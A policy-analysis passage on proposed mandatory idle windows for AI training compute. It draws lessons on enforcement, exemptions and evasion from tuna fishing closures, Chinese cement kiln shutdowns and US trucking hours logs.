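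A disabled vessel can have its closure cut from 64 days to 40 if a mechanical or structural failure, a fire or an explosion kept it from going to sea for at least 75 consecutive days outside the closure period. Its government must apply within 30 days of the end of the breakdown and send evidence. The commission removes the vessel's name and flag from the file and circulates it to the other members, any of which can block the request within 15 days. If none objects, the vessel gets the shorter closure and must carry an observer.

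An owner therefore gives up at least 75 days of fishing to gain 24, so nobody would fake a breakdown to get the credit. Scaled down to a 72-hour window, the same terms would require a site to be down for 84 hours in a row and would then shorten its window to 45 hours. Almost no AI site would qualify, since training failures are frequent but short. The tuna rule shows that credit for repairs can be protected from abuse, but only with terms so narrow that an AI law might as well omit the credit.

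### How inspectors watch the boats

The basic check is that a vessel must be in port, where officials can see it, when a closure begins. It may stay at sea only if it carries an observer from an international dolphin-protection program, and it still may not cast a net or touch its floating devices.

Governments also have to send the commission satellite tracking data from the vessels, but only every two months and up to 90 days late. The data can support a later case but would not help the commission stop a breach in progress. National governments handle punishment. Guatemala's order for 2026 provides for confiscating gear and catch, according to Jocol's *Veda de atún en el Pacífico inicia en agosto* (2026). The commission's rules also forbid anyone to land or transfer tuna known to come from fishing that broke them, which serves the same purpose as making a developer delete the weights from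 an unauthorized run.

Peru lets its vessels catch other species during the tuna closure if they have permits and an accredited observer aboard, according to Andina's *Perú establece medidas para pesca de atunes* (2026). Allowing inference during an idle period would be a similar exemption, but an AI auditor would find it harder to tell inference from training than the observer does to tell an anchovy from a tuna by sight.

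### Catching up after the closure

Fishing crews adapted to the closures quickly. Observer records from Mexican purse seiners between 1992 and 2008 show that after the 2002 closure began, the boats spent less time in port and cast their nets more often, with about the same success rate. The crews had probably moved repairs and rest into the closed weeks. AI companies would likewise move server maintenance into the mandatory idle periods.

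Much of the fleet fishes around fish-aggregating devices, rafts that carry satellite buoys and attract tuna as they drift. The rafts keep attracting fish while the boats are in port, which helps crews catch up after a closure. To limit this stockpile, the current rules forbid crews to put out new devices in the 15 days before their closure, and the largest vessels must also take in as many devices as they fished around in those days. The remaining devices stay at sea. A developer that spends an idle window generating synthetic data builds up a similar stock, and a ban on preparing for the window would be just as incomplete.

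In 2009 the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) tried a narrower rule. For two months it banned fishing around fish-aggregating devices but allowed other tuna fishing. According to the commission, about 70% of the vessels active that year kept fishing during those months, and the next month, October, brought the fleet's largest monthly skipjack catch on record. This suggests that a short, partial stop can leave the yearly total almost unchanged, though one record month can't show how much of the catch the boats had postponed.

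### Closed days and fleet size

A closure limits days, so its effect depends on how much each fleet can catch in a day. Maunder and Aires-da-Silva (2026), in *Evaluation of Potential Fleet Capacity Increases at the IATTC*, give the formula that commission staff use. If the pressure on the fish is to stay the same, it reduces to

closed days needed = 365 − (365 − closed days now) × (old capacity ÷ new capacity)

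Capacity is the volume of the tanks in which the boats store fish. In May 2026 the working fleet had a capacity of 272,786 cubic meters. Starting from a 64-day closure, adding 20,000 cubic meters would require about 21 more closed days. Countries have asked to add nearly 76,000 cubic meters, which would require 66 more closed days.

By the same formula, a fixed idle window would soon do little to limit AI training compute. Suppose a company's sites are idle for 12 days a year and its compute grows fivefold annually. To hold the company's yearly training compute at its present level, a legislator would have to require 294 idle days after one year and 351 after two.

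The tuna fleet has grown too, though far more slowly. Members agreed in 2002 to restrict its size and set a target of 158,000 cubic meters, which the fleet has exceeded ever since. The active fleet's capacity rose by a third, from about 218,000 cubic meters in June 2002 to 291,000 in June 2026, according to IATTC's *Utilization of Vessel Capacity* (2026), although the commission describes total capacity as largely stable. Part of the increase is due to better measurement, since most of the 2002 volumes were estimates, and part comes from boats that already had a right to become active. The commission also granted new capacity to several countries.

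Counting tanks misses some of the growth, because crews can also put out more fish-aggregating devices. According to Colombia's *Proposal to Amend Resolution C-25-01* (2026), a limit on each ship's active devices took effect in mid-2017 to control that growth. IATTC staff later warned that trends in fishing with these devices could still undo the intended effect of the 72-day closure and the other limits.

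Fleet growth often leads to closures, rather than closures causing fleets to grow. Maunder and Aires-da-Silva describe how the fleet expanded in the 1960s and 1970s to meet demand for canned tuna, until the main yellowfin area had to close for three or four months a year. Many owners could not make money in the rest of the season. A large part of the fleet moved to the western Pacific, and capacity fell by 27%. A long enough closure can therefore shrink a fleet, at least when the boats have somewhere else to go.

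### Did the closure save the tuna?

All three tuna species are now healthy. IATTC's *Staff Recommendations for Management and Data Collection, 2026* (2026) puts the chance that fishing pressure exceeds the target at no more than 7% for any of them. The closure probably helped, since crews can't make up for every day lost in port. But the fishery had a record year in 2024 despite a 72-day closure, because of a large skipjack catch.

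The most striking improvement came from a different rule. In 2022 the commission began to count each vessel's catch of bigeye, then the species most in need of protection. A vessel that catches more than 1,200 tonnes in a year gets 10 extra days of closure the next year, rising in steps to 22 extra days above 2,400 tonnes. Bigeye catches then fell by 31%, from about 61,000 tonnes a year to 42,000, and the fishing pressure on young bigeye halved. The general closure stayed at 72 days until 2026, so it can't explain the change. Commission staff credit the individual limits for most of the improvement.

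A general closure treats careful and careless crews alike, whereas the bigeye rule penalised each owner for the harm the commission wanted to reduce. For AI, this favours limits tied to what a company's models do rather than the same idle calendar for every company, provided regulators can measure that behaviour as reliably as a port official can weigh fish. The rule is also good evidence that extra idle time works as a penalty, since owners evidently cared about losing 10 days.

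The closure has outlasted some of its original reasons. The staff's central estimate is that the present fleet could meet their proposed target with one closed day a year, although they also see about a 20% chance that it needs more than 72. They proposed cutting the closure gradually, to 50 days in the first three years. An earlier IATTC document describes another scheme, which would abolish the fixed closure and let owners trade fishing days. At the 2026 annual meeting the members could not agree on new measures for tropical tuna, so the existing ones stay in force (ISSF's *IATTC Makes Some Progress But Defers Key Tuna Management Decisions*). A law on idle windows should have an expiry date, so that the windows end unless they are renewed.

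### Cement kilns in winter

China makes about half of the world's cement, and every winter it shuts down many of its kilns. Officials tried the shutdowns in the far northwestern region of Xinjiang in the winter of 2014–15. The industry and environment ministries extended them across the north a year later and in 2016 set standard dates for each region, from a little over three months in parts of the northwest to five months in the coldest provinces. In 2020 they made the shutdowns a permanent policy. Southern provinces have their own shutdowns, usually shorter, around the Lunar New Year and in the hot or rainy seasons.

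The ministries wanted to cut pollution in winter, when each tonne does more harm because northern cities burn a great deal of coal for heating and the weather often traps the smoke. They also wanted to limit overproduction, because the industry had far more kilns than it needed and this kept prices and profits low.

The rule stops only the kiln, not the rest of the factory. A kiln heats limestone and other materials to about 1,450°C to produce hard lumps called clinker, which a separate mill grinds into cement. Clinker keeps for months if it stays dry, so a company can stockpile it in autumn and continue grinding and selling cement while the kiln is cold. An AI developer can similarly stockpile data before an idle window, but clinker is the main ingredient of cement, so a stock of it replaces more of the stopped machine's output than stockpiled data would.

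Kilns that supply heat to homes or burn household or hazardous waste were largely exempt under the 2016 rules, though the ministries told them to reduce output. The exemption makes sense because towns need heating in January and the waste must be disposed of, but it also gives owners of ordinary kilns a reason to start burning waste. An idle-window law that exempted every site with a hospital among its customers would similarly give operators a reason to sign one up. It is better to limit exempt kilns to the output their public service requires, although officials then have to judge how much that is.

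A working kiln is hard to hide because it is a rotating steel tube, often more than 60 meters long, with a hot chimney, a large electricity bill and frequent truck traffic. Chinese kilns also have instruments in the chimney that report emissions continuously. Even so, industry groups have often complained about companies that ignore the mandatory stop or restart early while their competitors stay shut. Local officials' reluctance to punish an important employer is a bigger problem than detection. American regulators might be similarly reluctant to punish a leading AI developer.

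Compulsory kiln stoppages did not obviously reduce China's cement output. The country produced about 2.4 billion tonnes in both 2015 and 2020, even as the policy spread. Builders in the north pour little concrete in freezing weather, so many of the idle weeks fell when demand was low, and kilns had spare capacity to produce more during the rest of the year. Output fell sharply only later, when the property market collapsed.

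Prices rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, and the industry made record profits by the end of the decade. The stops probably contributed by limiting supply, but coal also became more expensive and the government was closing old plants. In the 2020s prices fell despite longer stops, because demand was falling faster. Chinese regulators have also fined cement companies for fixing prices. A safety or pollution rule that makes every competitor stop at once can also limit supply, and companies may come to support it for that reason.

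The effect on emissions is difficult to separate from that of China's other pollution measures, including stricter limits on kilns and the replacement of coal stoves in northern villages. An idle kiln emits nothing, but if the company makes the same clinker in another month, the yearly total stays the same. The policy can still achieve its aim, because moving smoke from January to June reduces pollution in the season when it does the most harm. AI training has no comparable season that anyone can predict, so a developer that only moves its training from one week to another has not made anyone safer.

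### Truck drivers and the electronic log

American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period before they must take 10 consecutive hours off duty. They also have weekly limits. The limits are meant to prevent crashes caused by tired drivers.

For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were so easy to falsify that some truckers called them comic books. Since December 2017 most drivers have had to use an electronic logging device connected to the engine. It records when the truck moves, how far it goes and roughly where it is. The driver can add notes and correct some entries, but can't reduce the driving time the device recorded automatically.

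Trucks with engines from before model year 2000 are exempt from electronic logging devices, as are many short-haul drivers and drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30. Exempt drivers must still obey the limits on hours. If a device breaks, the driver goes back to paper and the company normally has eight days to repair it. An idle-window law could copy this treatment. If a data center's meter fails, inspectors should visit more often until it is repaired, because otherwise the company would have little reason to hurry.

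FMCSA, which enforces the limits, predicted that the devices would prevent about 1,800 crashes and save 26 lives a year. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested that prediction in a 2021 study. Most large trucking companies had adopted electronic logs before the law required them, so the mandate mainly affected small companies and drivers who owned their trucks. The researchers used federal records of roadside inspections, violations and crashes to compare these groups before and after enforcement began.

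Violations of the hours limits fell sharply and immediately, most of all among the smallest operators, which had the most room to improve. But the researchers found no fall in crashes, and small operators received more citations for unsafe driving, including speeding. Drivers who could no longer use paper records to exceed the limits probably tried to cover the same distance in less time.

The study covers only the first period of strict enforcement, and crashes are rare enough that it could have missed a small benefit. Large companies are also an imperfect comparison, since their drivers and routes differ from those of a one-truck business. The finding on compliance is more reliable than the finding on crashes. Still, if the devices had prevented a large share of crashes, the drop should have been visible among the companies that had changed most.

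The device works well when the truck is moving, because the truck has one engine and is nearly always being driven for work. It works less well when the truck is parked, because the engine data look the same whether the driver is resting or loading freight. A driver who spends three hours loading can record the time as rest. The limit also applies to the driver, not the truck, so two drivers who take turns can keep a truck on the road almost continuously. A company could do much the same by moving a training run from an idle site to one that is still operating.

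### What carries over

| Industry | What has to stop | How officials check | Main exemption | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile mills, 1833–1853 | Work by women and children outside set hours; Parliament refused to stop the engines | Inspectors and registers | Water mills could make up lost time | Evasion by relays, mostly ended by fixed hours; output kept growing |
| Eastern Pacific tuna | Large net vessels, for 64 consecutive days a year | Vessels in port, observers, satellite data | 24 days off the closure after a breakdown of at least 75 days | More fishing outside the closure; bigeye recovered mainly through individual limits |
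| Chinese cement | Kilns, for three to five months in the north | Chimney instruments, electricity use, visits | Kilns that supply heat or burn waste | National output about the same in 2020 as in 2015 |
| American trucking | A driver, for 10 hours after at most 11 hours of driving | Device connected to the engine | Old engines, many short trips | Better compliance, more speeding, no measured fall in crashes |

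A rule is easier to enforce when it stops something that an outsider can see or measure. Factory inspectors could not enforce the limits on working hours when factories used relays, until Parliament fixed the hours of work. Anyone can see that a tuna boat in port isn't fishing, and truckers broke the hours limits less often once a device connected to the engine recorded their driving time. The cement stops suggest that officials must also be willing to punish the breaches they can see.

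This is an argument for switching off AI chips wherever a company can spare them. A developer could power down the halls it uses only for training and let inspectors seal them, while its mixed halls kept running under closer supervision. It would give up the income that the example rule would otherwise let it earn from the sealed chips, but it would deal with fewer auditors. Some companies might prefer that, particularly if their chips were badly suited to serving customers.

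Companies also recover much of the time they lose. Tuna crews cast their nets more often, Gardner's workers produced in 11 hours what they had produced in 12, and the cement industry had spare kilns. The trucking study is the most worrying case, because drivers seem to have made up the time by taking risks. An AI company that lost three days shortly before a planned release might be tempted to cut three days of safety testing. Legislators could reduce this temptation by letting tests of finished models continue during the idle period, as the example rule does, and inspectors could ask whether a developer had shortened its tests in the following weeks.

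The evidence does not establish the common claim that capacity grows to fill whatever time a rule permits. Tuna fleets and cotton mills grew mainly because demand grew, China had too many kilns before the winter stops began, and the trucking study did not measure the number of trucks. The tuna record supports a narrower claim, that a limit on time leaves capacity free to grow, so regulators have to keep lengthening the idle period or its effect will fade. The tuna commission has kept up because its active fleet has grown by only a little over 1% a year since 2002, but no legislature could lengthen an idle period fast enough to keep up with fivefold growth.
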